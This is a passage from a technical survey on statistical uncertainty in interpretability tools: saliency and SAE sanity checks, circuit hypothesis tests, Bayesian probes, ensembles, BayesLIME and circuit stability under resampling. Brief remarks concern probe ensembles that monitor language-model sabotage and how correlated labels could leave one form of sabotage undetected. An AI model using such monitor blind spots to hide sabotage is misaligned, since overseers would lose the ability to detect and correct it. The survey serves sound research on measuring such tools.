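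Maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the input image. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed the change, but the rank correlation between the old and new maps, with the sign of each score included, fell to zero almost immediately.

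However, whether a method passes can depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on specially built tasks, such as classifying images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these tasks. Failure on one dataset is therefore a reason to distrust a method's maps for similar data, but it does not prove that the maps never depend on the model.

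### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the normal models and several randomised versions, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in a text had activated the feature. The score is the AUROC of these judgments, so 0.5 is chance.

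For the largest model, the results for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector. The individual random-network features listed in the paper's appendix scored between about 0.65 and 0.97. One that responds to the word "vegetables" scored 0.96. Another, labeled "polite expressions of gratitude", scored 0.946, although in every example shown it activates on the letters "cou" in words like "couple" and "découvrir".

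Most of these features are simple. A random network preserves the identity of words, so an SAE can find a feature for a single word, and a language model can easily label it. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Only trained models had features that were active on many words and still matched their labels well. The scores also differed more between trained and random models when the models were small.

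SAEs can therefore find learned features, but the score does not distinguish them from other features. If features from random and trained networks are equally likely to score above 0.9, such a score shouldn't change the probability that a feature reflects something the model learned. A high score combined with a wide spread over words should raise that probability.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion by randomising the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B but fixed some parts at random values, such as the directions in the dictionary. In a milder version, the directions could move during training but had to stay close to their random starting points. The restricted SAEs came close to normal ones on four standard measures:

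| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score of automated labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs still learned a good deal. The milder restriction requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. The near-ties show that SAEs can score well without freely learned directions, but they don't prove that normal SAEs learn nothing of value.

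Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rarely active. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Explained variance was therefore a poor guide to how many of the features an SAE had recovered.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit claim needs a different comparison, since the question is whether this particular set of connections is special. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised five tests for a fixed circuit. They applied them to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers:

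- Induction: continuing a repeated sequence, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley"
- Indirect object: completing "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"
- Greater-than: choosing a later year to complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19"
- Docstring: predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function

| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if the null is | Circuits that passed |
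|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often (40–60% of inputs) | Not rejected | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the model's performance is unrelated to its original performance | Not rejected | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection matters more than removing a randomly added one, over 90% of the time | Not rejected for any connection | Induction, docstring |
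| Sufficiency | The circuit imitates the model better than a random circuit does less than 90% of the time | Rejected | All four, against random circuits of some sizes |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | Rejected | All four against circuits from the rest of the model; all but docstring against circuits from the whole model |

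Two artificial circuits, compiled into transformers from known programs, passed the first three tests, which suggests the tests are not impossibly strict.

To test sufficiency, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a candidate had to beat at least 96 of them to reject the null at the 5% level. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits did so even against random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which is strong evidence that both are far better than random. But both failed the test of minimality, which requires every part of a circuit to be needed. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little loss.

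Passing the equivalence, independence and minimality tests is limited evidence that a circuit is good, because the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, and too little data makes it hard to reject. For example, a circuit that did worse than the full model on eight of ten inputs would still pass the equivalence test, while one that did worse on eighty of a hundred would fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a bad circuit.

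### From a p-value to a probability

Rejecting a null hypothesis counts against one rival explanation. If a sentiment probe on a trained network beats those on random networks, then the network's architecture and the words in the input probably don't explain all of the probe's accuracy. The model might still not use the information, and the probe might be detecting something that only correlates with sentiment in the dataset. A p-value of 0.05 also doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. That chance also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how often the test detects real effects.

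Suppose a researcher tests whether a particular feature is related to deception. She gives this a 50% chance in advance, and her test detects 80% of real relationships. If the result is significant at the 5% level, the probability that the relationship is real is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.025), or 94%.

Now suppose she tests all 16,384 features of an SAE, of which 100 are related to deception. The test finds 80 of these. It also flags about 814 (5%) of the other 16,284. Only 80 of the 894 findings are real, so a finding at the same significance level now has a 9% chance of being true.

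The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it misses many real effects. Shi and colleagues used it when they tested every connection in a circuit for minimality.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false-discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05 / m. She finds the largest k at which the p-value is no higher than this limit, and accepts the first k results. Suppose ten tests give these p-values:

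0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019, 0.032, 0.045, 0.20, 0.41, 0.63, 0.88

Six of the p-values are below 0.05. The limits rise in steps of 0.005. The fourth p-value (0.019) is within its limit of 0.020, but the fifth (0.032) exceeds its limit of 0.025, and all later ones exceed theirs. Four results therefore pass, compared with two under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.005.

A false-discovery rate is closer to calibration than a p-value because it concerns how often reported findings are true. But it is an average over all the reported findings, and the lower-ranked ones are usually less certain than the higher-ranked ones. The standard guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence, and tests on SAE features may not meet that condition.

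Combining such corrections with random networks can take a lot of compute. The smallest possible p-value with B random networks is 1 / (B + 1), so running the appendix test separately for each of 16,384 features would require 327,679 random networks to meet a Bonferroni threshold. Shuffling labels takes far less compute, but it tests only whether a feature and a label are related. A correction can remove the flukes from such a list but leave features that respond to single words, which an untrained network would also have.

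## Bayesian and ensemble methods for probes and input attribution

Unlike significance tests, Bayesian methods produce a probability that a claim is true. The researcher states how plausible each possible answer is before seeing any data (the prior), then updates this with each new label or experiment to get the posterior. Ensembles are a rougher substitute, in which the researcher trains many versions of a tool and looks at how much their answers differ.

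### Gaussian process probes

An ordinary probe is a single classifier. When labels are scarce, many classifiers fit them about equally well, and training returns one without indicating how much the others differ. In 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, which they called a Gaussian process probe (GPP).

For an activation a, let g(a) be the chance that an input with this activation has the property. Before it has any labels, GPP gives g(a) a Beta(ε, ε) distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1. The two parameters of a Beta distribution work like counts of positive and negative examples, so the mean is the first parameter divided by their sum. If ε is below 1, most of the probability lies near 0 and 1, which suits properties that an input either clearly has or clearly lacks. If ε is 1, all values are equally likely,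 and if it is above 1, values near 0.5 are the most likely.

A positive label at this activation adds a fixed strength s to the first parameter, and a negative label adds s to the second. Wang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 and s = 5, which gives these results:

| Labels seen at this activation | Distribution of g(a) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 50% | 0.46 |
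| One positive | Beta(5.1, 0.1) | 98% | 0.06 |
| One positive, one negative | Beta(5.1, 5.1) | 50% | 0.15 |

The mean is 50% both with no labels, because nothing is known, and with two conflicting labels, because the evidence points to a real ambiguity. The standard deviation is much smaller in the second case. The 98% comes from a single positive label and depends heavily on the settings. With ε = 1 and s = 1, the same label would give Beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 67%.

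A label should also affect predictions for similar activations. GPP arranges this by approximating the Beta distribution with a normally distributed quantity f(a) that it passes through the sigmoid function. It builds f as the difference between two random functions, one for evidence in favour of the property and one for evidence against. Each is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any set of activations follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at two activations move together:

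k(a, a′) = ln(1/ε + 1) × cosine of the angle between (a, 1) and (a′, 1)

The extra 1 at the end of each vector acts as the constant term in an ordinary probe. With this kernel, each random function is linear in the rescaled activations, so GPP is a Bayesian version of the linear probe. Standard matrix formulas give the posterior of f without iterative training. Suppose the only data are one activation with a positive label. For a new activation that points in the same direction, the mean of g is again about 98%. It falls to about 81% if the cosine is 0.5, and to the original 50% if the two vectors are at right angles.

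GPP reports three numbers for each input:

- Judged probability is the mean of g(a).
- Episteme is the negative entropy of the distribution of g(a), which rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated.
- Alea is the average uncertainty about the label that would remain if g(a) were known. It runs from 0 for a clear-cut case to 0.69 for an even split.

For the claim that an olive is a fruit, which about 60% of people accept, GPP returned a judged probability of 57%, an episteme of 2.3 and an alea of 0.63. For the claim that an olive on a tree is a "blicket", the invented word with a single example, it returned 91%, with an episteme of only 0.49. Someone who saw only the judged probabilities would trust the second claim more. The 91% also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' own standard that a probe should not give probabilities near 0 or 1 when episteme is low.

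The researchers tested GPP on 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of coloured objects in coloured rooms. GPP ranked images about as well as ordinary linear probes, and needed as few as 10 labels for the colour concepts. To test how GPP handles ambiguity, the researchers randomly changed some positive labels to negative, so that 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% stayed positive. The judged probabilities tracked these shares, clustering around 0.5 when the true share was 50% and episteme was high.

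This is good evidence that GPP can estimate a known degree of ambiguity, but the ambiguity was in the labels, not in the network. Alea is high whenever inputs with similar activations have different labels. That can happen because the concept is vague, the labels are noisy, or the layer doesn't encode the property, and alea doesn't distinguish between these causes.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probe's uncertainty could be used to detect inputs unlike its training data. GPP performed about as well as the best of several specialised methods on 3D Shapes and on photographs. But this was an easy test because the unfamiliar inputs were images of pure random noise. An overseer would be more worried about inputs that look normal but differ subtly from the training data.

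All of these experiments used image models, and no one seems to have applied GPP to a language model since. The closest work is *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025), which fits Bayesian linear regressions that each predict one layer's activations from those of the previous layer. It combines the results into a score for a language model's uncertainty when answering a multiple-choice question, and reports that this score improves on the usual baseline, the probability of the model's top answer. The score concerns whether an answer is right, not which concepts the model represents.

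### What an agent with limited data can learn

Information theory gives another way to describe what a probe finds. The entropy of a property is the uncertainty about it, measured in bits, and the mutual information between a representation and the property is the number of bits by which the representation reduces that uncertainty. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar, and under mild conditions a language model does not lose any either, so its activations contain exactly as much of that information as the raw text does.

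That conclusion assumes someone who already knows all the true probabilities. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) consider instead an agent, a hypothetical reasoner with stated prior beliefs and a limited dataset. The agent's surprise at an outcome is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that outcome. Bayesian mutual information is then:

average surprise without the representation − average surprise with it

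The averages use the true frequencies of cases rather than the agent's beliefs, so the result can be negative, as in this small version of an example from the paper. Two fair coins are independent, but the agent wrongly believes that they match two thirds of the time. Before seeing the first coin, it gives each side of the second coin a probability of 1/2, so its surprise is 1 bit. After seeing the first coin, it gives the true outcome a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, so its average surprise rises by 0.085 bits to 1.085. The agent would instead expect its uncertainty to fall to 0.918 bits, a gain of 0.082. A posterior can thus become more confident and less accurate at once, and detecting this requires a comparison with real outcomes.

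An activation contains hundreds of numbers, so in a handful of examples some will match the labels by chance. An agent with a weak prior mistakes these coincidences for patterns.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured this by training probes on growing amounts of data, from a single example to a whole annotated corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. The probes predicted a word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to another word. For grammatical relations in English, activations from BERT and two similar models had negative Bayesian mutual information when data were scarce, meaning the agent would have done better by ignoring them and guessing from how common each relation was. fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, helped from the start. With plenty of English data, activations from ALBERT, a relative of BERT, were the most informative.

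The researchers also gave each word a random vector. Information was much harder to extract from these vectors, but with enough data the results slowly approached those for fastText. The advantage of a trained representation therefore depends on how many labels the probe receives, so a comparison with a random network could find a large gap at one dataset size and almost none at another.

The curves show how easily an agent can extract a property, which is more useful than saying that all representations contain the same information, but they don't give an uncertainty interval for any individual claim. The exact posterior for a neural probe has no simple formula, so Pimentel and Cotterell used the most probable weights.

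### Ensembles of probes

An ensemble is simpler to build than a Gaussian process. A researcher trains many probes, varying the data sample, random seed or layer, and looks at the spread of their predictions. If 100 probes all return 0.5 for an input, the lack of spread suggests that the input is ambiguous. If half return 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the wide spread suggests that more labels would help.

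This reasoning assumes that individual probes can detect ambiguity, and they may not. Wang and colleagues compared GPP with an ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a bootstrap sample (a dataset of the original size drawn with replacement). When exactly half of the truly positive examples kept their positive labels, and the ensemble had eight or more examples, about half of its predictions were above 0.8 and about half were below 0.2. The predictions averaged out to the right rate over many inputs, but almost every one was overconfident. This is probably because a linear probe on a long activation vector can fit a few noisy labels perfectly, so it fits the noise as if it were a pattern.

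*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) studies the disagreement between copies of a model whose weights have been rounded to different degrees. It reviews a related earlier study of whole language models, in which measures of uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions.

Disagreement also misses errors that all the probes share. Suppose that each probe's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ. For an ensemble of M probes:

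- the average prediction has an error variance of ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M
- the expected variance between the probes is (1 − ρ)σ²

If ρ is 0.8 and M is 100, the average has about 80% of a single probe's error variance, but the spread between the probes reflects only 20% of it. Adding more probes barely changes either figure.

Probes trained on the same labels can make correlated errors. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage by language models, includes an ensemble with one linear probe at each of six layers. The layers give the probes somewhat different evidence, but all six learn from the same labelled transcripts. If the labels consistently missed one form of sabotage, all six probes would learn to ignore it, and their agreement would wrongly suggest low uncertainty.

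The choice of training labels affects a probe's measured performance. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. They compared three ways of labelling the training answers: word overlap with a reference answer, a model that compares meanings, and Google's Gemini as a judge. Probes trained on Gemini's labels had the highest AUROC, but Gemini was also the study's default judge of correctness, so the comparison may favour its labels. Still, an ensemble trained only on word-overlap labels would not show that other labels lead to different predictions.

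The same study suggests that sampling noise is often not the main problem. The probes reached a useful AUROC with 128 to 256 labelled examples, and more labels added little for the most informative activations. Performance dropped much more when Srey and colleagues moved the probes to a different type of question, a shift that also causes problems for alarm thresholds. The members of an ensemble trained on one type of question can agree closely and still fail on another.

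### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Input attribution has a different source of noise, the random sampling of altered inputs. LIME, a popular method, explains a single prediction by making many altered copies of the input, for example by hiding parts of an image, and recording the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and reports the formula's coefficients as the importance of each part. KernelSHAP does the same with weights from game theory, chosen so that the coefficients estimate each part's fair share of the prediction, known as its Shapley value. Two runs on the same input can use different copies and so give quite different explanations.

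In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) turned both methods into Bayesian regressions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Let z list which parts of the input are present in an altered copy, and let π(z) be its weight. The model's output y is then:

y = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + error, where the error is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

The coefficients φ are the importances. Copies close to the original have a large π(z), so the formula has to fit them more tightly. The prior puts each coefficient near zero with variance σ², and σ² has a deliberately vague prior of its own. If Z is the table of altered copies, W the matrix of weights and Y the list of outputs, the posterior is:

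- mean: (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ ZᵀWY
- covariance: σ²(ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

The mean equals the importance that ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP would report with the same weights. The covariance adds a credible interval, a range that contains the coefficient with a chosen probability, such as 95%, if the assumptions hold. In one example, LIME gave contradictory explanations of a prediction about a criminal defendant when it used 100 altered copies and when it used 2,000. The intervals from BayesLIME overlapped with 100 copies, so it was unclear which attribute mattered most, but with 2,000 they clearly ranked the defendant's sex first.

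Slack and colleagues then measured calibration. They computed 95% intervals from 100 altered copies and counted how often these contained the importance that the same method found with 10,000 copies:

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| Loan applicants | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| Photographs (four classes) | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits (seven classes) | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

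BayesLIME's calibration is close to the target throughout, while BayesSHAP is somewhat overconfident on several datasets. The intervals became badly calibrated with strong priors. Few interpretability tools have had their stated confidence checked this directly, but the test treats the linear formula's own answer with more data as the "true" importance, so it does not cover errors in the formula itself.

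The posterior also indicates how many more copies to make. The user chooses a confidence level and a margin W, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval. After S initial copies, the number still needed is:

G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/c)²) − S

Here s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight of a copy, and c is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If S = 200, s² = 0.05, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.05, the formula gives 615 copies in total, or 415 more than the initial 200. Halving the margin to 0.025 quadruples the total to 2,459. In tests on images of the digit 4, the intervals were close to the requested size, but at the stricter settings the number of copies needed ranged from 200 to 20,000 depending on the image. Using a fixed number for all inputs would therefore waste computation on some and leave others too uncertain.

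BayesLIME can also favour copies whose outputs it predicts with the least certainty. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026) object in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* that this rule ignores how close a copy is to the original input. Their method, EAGLE, multiplies the uncertainty by closeness. It needed 310 to 390 copies to narrow the posterior as much as BayesLIME did with 500. Across six datasets, the average overlap between the five most important features in repeated runs rose from 0.62–0.77 to 0.78–0.86.

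These gains in efficiency and stability don't guarantee better coverage. An analyst can always get a narrower interval by making stronger assumptions. As Chugh and colleagues strengthened the prior in one of EAGLE's tests, their measure of how far the posterior had narrowed kept improving. But at the strongest setting, repeated explanations became less consistent on three of the four tabular datasets.

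### Uncertainty about concepts

Users often want to know which concepts, rather than which pixels, mattered to a model. Concept explanations usually start with a probe for each concept, such as "wing", then estimate how much that concept contributes to a class, such as "plane". *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, by Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), gives two reasons why these estimates are noisy. The concept may be missing from the images used for the explanation, or the model's activations may barely encode it.

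Their method, U-ACE, does not need labelled examples of each concept. It uses CLIP, a model from OpenAI that measures how well an image matches a phrase. For a given image and concept, let θ be the angle between CLIP's vectors for the two. A second angle, α, measures how badly the activations of the model under study reproduce CLIP's scores for that concept across the whole dataset. U-ACE assumes that the true score lies between cos(θ + α) and cos(θ − α), which is the same as:

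cos θ cos α ± sin θ sin α

If θ is 60° and α is 10°, the score is 0.49 ± 0.15. If α is 30°, which means the activations encode the concept less well, the score is 0.43 ± 0.43. U-ACE then fits a Bayesian linear regression from concept scores to the model's outputs, with a prior that pulls each concept's importance towards zero in proportion to the noise in its score.

Piratla and colleagues tested U-ACE on a scene classifier. They compared its rankings of concepts with those from a regression on human labels, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. U-ACE scored 0.09 and 0.11 on two image collections, and three other methods scored between 0.13 and 0.41. They also tested it on an object classifier that relied on known irrelevant cues, such as doors for the class "doormat". U-ACE ranked the cue among its top 50 concepts for 36 of 40 classes, and two other methods did so for 31 and 29.

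The gains show that accounting for noise improves the ranking of concepts, but not how often an interval contains a concept's true importance, which is unknown for these networks. Piratla and colleagues also found that estimating a concept's direction many times, as an ensemble would, gave a poor measure of uncertainty. U-ACE leaves out the uncertainty that arises when CLIP has not learned a concept.

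### Intervals for different kinds of variation

Recent work on attribution intervals measures several different kinds of variation, and an overseer needs to know which one an interval describes.

BayesLIME holds the model fixed and accounts for the randomness of the altered copies of the input. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) compares its intervals with how much attributions change when the model is retrained on bootstrap samples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) supports including this retraining variation, because any model is one sample from a random training process, but notes that there is still no principled framework for doing so. Whether to include it depends on the decision being made. A scientist who asks whether income predicts loan defaults should care about retraining, because a finding that vanishes in the next model is little evidence about the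 world. An auditor who has to approve one particular model needs to know what that model does, and the behaviour of models that nobody will deploy is largely irrelevant.

Conformal methods don't assume a particular error distribution. They measure errors on held-back cases and set an interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of them. Intervals for new cases of the same kind then contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average. The basic guarantee is an average over all cases, so coverage can be well below 90% for an unusual group. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) applies this approach to the contributions of whole types of input, such as images or text.

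*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a language model produces a sequence rather than a single number, so the analyst has to choose which output to explain. The analyst must also choose whether to divide the input into words, sentences or whole documents. Each choice can change the attribution, and an interval computed after these choices does not include their effect.

### Narrow intervals around the wrong formula

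All of these intervals treat some choices as fixed. *φ-Table* (2025), which attaches standard errors and confidence intervals to a regression summary of a model, states that its results are conditional on the features that an earlier attribution step selected. The other methods depend on similar choices, such as a linear formula, a kernel or a set of labels.

Suppose a filter flags a message if it contains exactly one of two words. A message containing both gets through. Deleting either word would get it flagged, but deleting both would not. If an analyst gives these four versions equal weight and fits a linear formula with a constant term, both words get an importance of zero, because each word raises the output in one context and lowers it in the other. With more copies of these versions, the credible intervals narrow around zero, and the analyst would become almost certain that neither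 word matters, although removing either one changes the outcome.

BayesLIME does give a warning in such cases. As the number of copies grows, the uncertainty about the coefficients shrinks to zero, but the estimated error of the linear fit settles at a level that reflects how badly the formula matches the model. In this example, the formula would always predict 0.5 when the answer is 0 or 1. Slack and colleagues found this error estimate useful for choosing between explanations. When they chose explanations by this estimate and hid the parts of digit images marked as important, people misidentified 30.7% of the digits, compared with 25.7% when they chose LIME explanations by its usual measure of fit. Like the residual risk of a circuit, this error estimate should be reported with the intervals, but it covers only the altered copies that the tool tried. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that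 their methods probably remain vulnerable to models built to fool LIME and SHAP by detecting altered inputs and producing harmless-looking outputs for them.

Probes rely on labels and a kernel instead of the linear formula, and they also leave open whether the network uses the information they find. One of the networks in the 3D Shapes experiments learned only to classify shapes and sizes, yet GPP could read colours from its activations almost as well as from those of a network trained on colours. Wang and colleagues explain that the network needed colour because it is the only cue that separates an object from its background. This explanation is convincing, but it comes from knowledge of the task, not from the probe's posterior. The posterior depends only on the activations and the labels, so it would have been just as narrow if the later layers had ignored colour.

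## Resampling the data behind a circuit

Researchers can test how stable a circuit is by searching for it again on slightly different data and counting how many connections recur. An ordinary credible interval doesn't work here because a circuit is a list of connections. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025) ran this test on a leading family of circuit-finding methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, and they argue that a reported circuit should come with a measure of its variability.

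### From causal effects to a circuit

These methods start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt brings out the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs in a detail that removes or changes the right answer. In the indirect-object task, a clean prompt might mention Lisa and Sara and end with "Lisa gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Lisa" with a different name. A task metric m measures performance, here the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

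An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. Its causal effect on an input x is the drop in the metric when this edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt and all others stay clean:

effect of e on x = m(x) − m(x with e corrupted)

The effect varies between prompts. Researchers want its average over all prompts of this kind, which they estimate with the average over their dataset.

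Exact effects require a separate run of the model for every edge, and OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the effects at once, using the gradient of the metric, which is the rate at which m changes as an activation changes:

effect of e on x ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient on the clean prompt

This shortcut assumes the metric changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the metric equals an activation up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The exact effect is 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives 0. A variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps from one prompt to the other. In this example the gradient is 1 along a third of the path, so EAP-IG gives 3 × 1/3 = 1. Depending on the version of EAP-IG, the steps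 run between the prompts' input vectors or between internal activations.

A selection rule then turns the scores into a circuit. Méloux and colleagues started with the 30 edges with the largest absolute scores and added more until the selection contained a path from input to output. The search drops edges that connect to nothing else, so the final circuit can have far fewer than 30. Each edge is either included or excluded, so a tiny change in score can add or remove an edge near the cutoff.

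### How much the circuits changed

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean. For EAP's approximations it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise of its own.

Averaging over prompts removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean and the dataset has 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean. Edges that score far above the cutoff should then stay in the circuit across resamples, while those close to it may appear in some and not others.

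Méloux and colleagues studied whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect object, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, which requires a verb that matches a singular or plural noun. They ran EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap datasets, on freshly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts.

They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 15, the index is 15/25, or 0.6, even though each contains 75% of the other's edges.

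The average index was 0.561 for bootstrap datasets, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. The averages hide large differences between tasks and models. In this table, "error" is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers:

| Task and model | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: error | Fresh data: overlap | Fresh data: error |
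|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 21% | 0.51 | 18% |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 69% | 0.76 | 22% |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 75% | 0.77 | 74% |
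| Agreement, GPT-2 | 1.00 | 8% | 1.00 | 6% |

Several of these circuits reproduce the model so badly that we can learn little about good circuits from their instability. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 is a fairer test, but its overlap under the bootstrap is still only 0.67.

Changing the analyst's settings could matter even more than changing the data. The researchers ran seven versions of the method on Llama Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. On the greater-than task, one version's circuit had an overlap of 0.086 with the median circuit. The two circuits had 10 and 28 edges and shared three, yet their error rates were almost identical, at 20% and 19%. On the indirect-object task, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14, but both circuits were wrong on about 69% of inputs.

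### Why the bootstrap looks worse than fresh data

The lower overlap under the bootstrap is surprising because bootstrap datasets only reuse old prompts, while fresh datasets contain new ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts.

Sampling theory does not predict such a gap. A large bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, but its average varies around the original average about as much as a fresh dataset's average, at the same size, varies around the population mean. Noise in the scores should therefore affect both kinds of circuit about equally.

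The bootstrap and fresh-data results are probably not directly comparable. On the indirect-object task, Llama's circuits were wrong on 66% of inputs under the bootstrap and 15% with fresh data, a gap that is hard to explain by resampling alone. The researchers used both an existing dataset and a prompt generator for this task, so the two sets of results may come from different kinds of prompts. Dataset size could also matter. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that larger datasets gave more consistent circuits in vision transformers.

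The average for paraphrases also leaves out the agreement task, which the researchers did not paraphrase. Across the five combinations that all three tests share, the average overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for paraphrases. The results show that circuits can change a lot under resampling, but not that paraphrasing is safer than resampling.

### The proposed bar of 0.8

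Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a circuit also report its average overlap across bootstrap datasets and the variability of its error. They suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, and adding a caveat to circuits below that threshold. They call the threshold tentative and want the field to discuss it.

Only one of the eight combinations in the table meets the threshold under the bootstrap, and that circuit, for agreement in GPT-2, has a single edge. Meeting the threshold is harder for other small circuits. If two seven-edge circuits differ by one swapped edge, their overlap is 6/8, or 0.75, which is too low. Two 1,000-edge circuits could differ by 100 swapped edges and still pass, with an overlap of 900/1,100, or 0.82.

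A report of a circuit's stability also needs to include the error itself, not just how much it varies. Llama's agreement circuits had an overlap of 0.80 on fresh data and their error hardly varied, but the error stayed at 77%. An overlap of 0.8 is therefore best used as a warning that a reported list of edges may depend on the sample, not as 80% confidence in a circuit.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) compares the overlap between circuits with the overlap expected by chance if each circuit were a random set of edges of the same size. For circuits found with different random seeds on the indirect-object task, the overlap was 0.53, or 205 times the chance level. The paper also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one. Containment was 0.93, so the circuits were mostly nested, and much of the apparent disagreement came from how many edges each one included.

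### Confidence intervals for individual edges

The bootstrap can also help choose a circuit's edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that some edges scored positive on some samples and negative on others. A positive score means the edge helps the model do the task, and a negative score means it hinders the model. Over 10 samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, and for 6.5% in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

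Their filter computes each edge's score on τ bootstrap datasets, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these scores, and forms the interval:

μ ± 1.96 × σ/√τ

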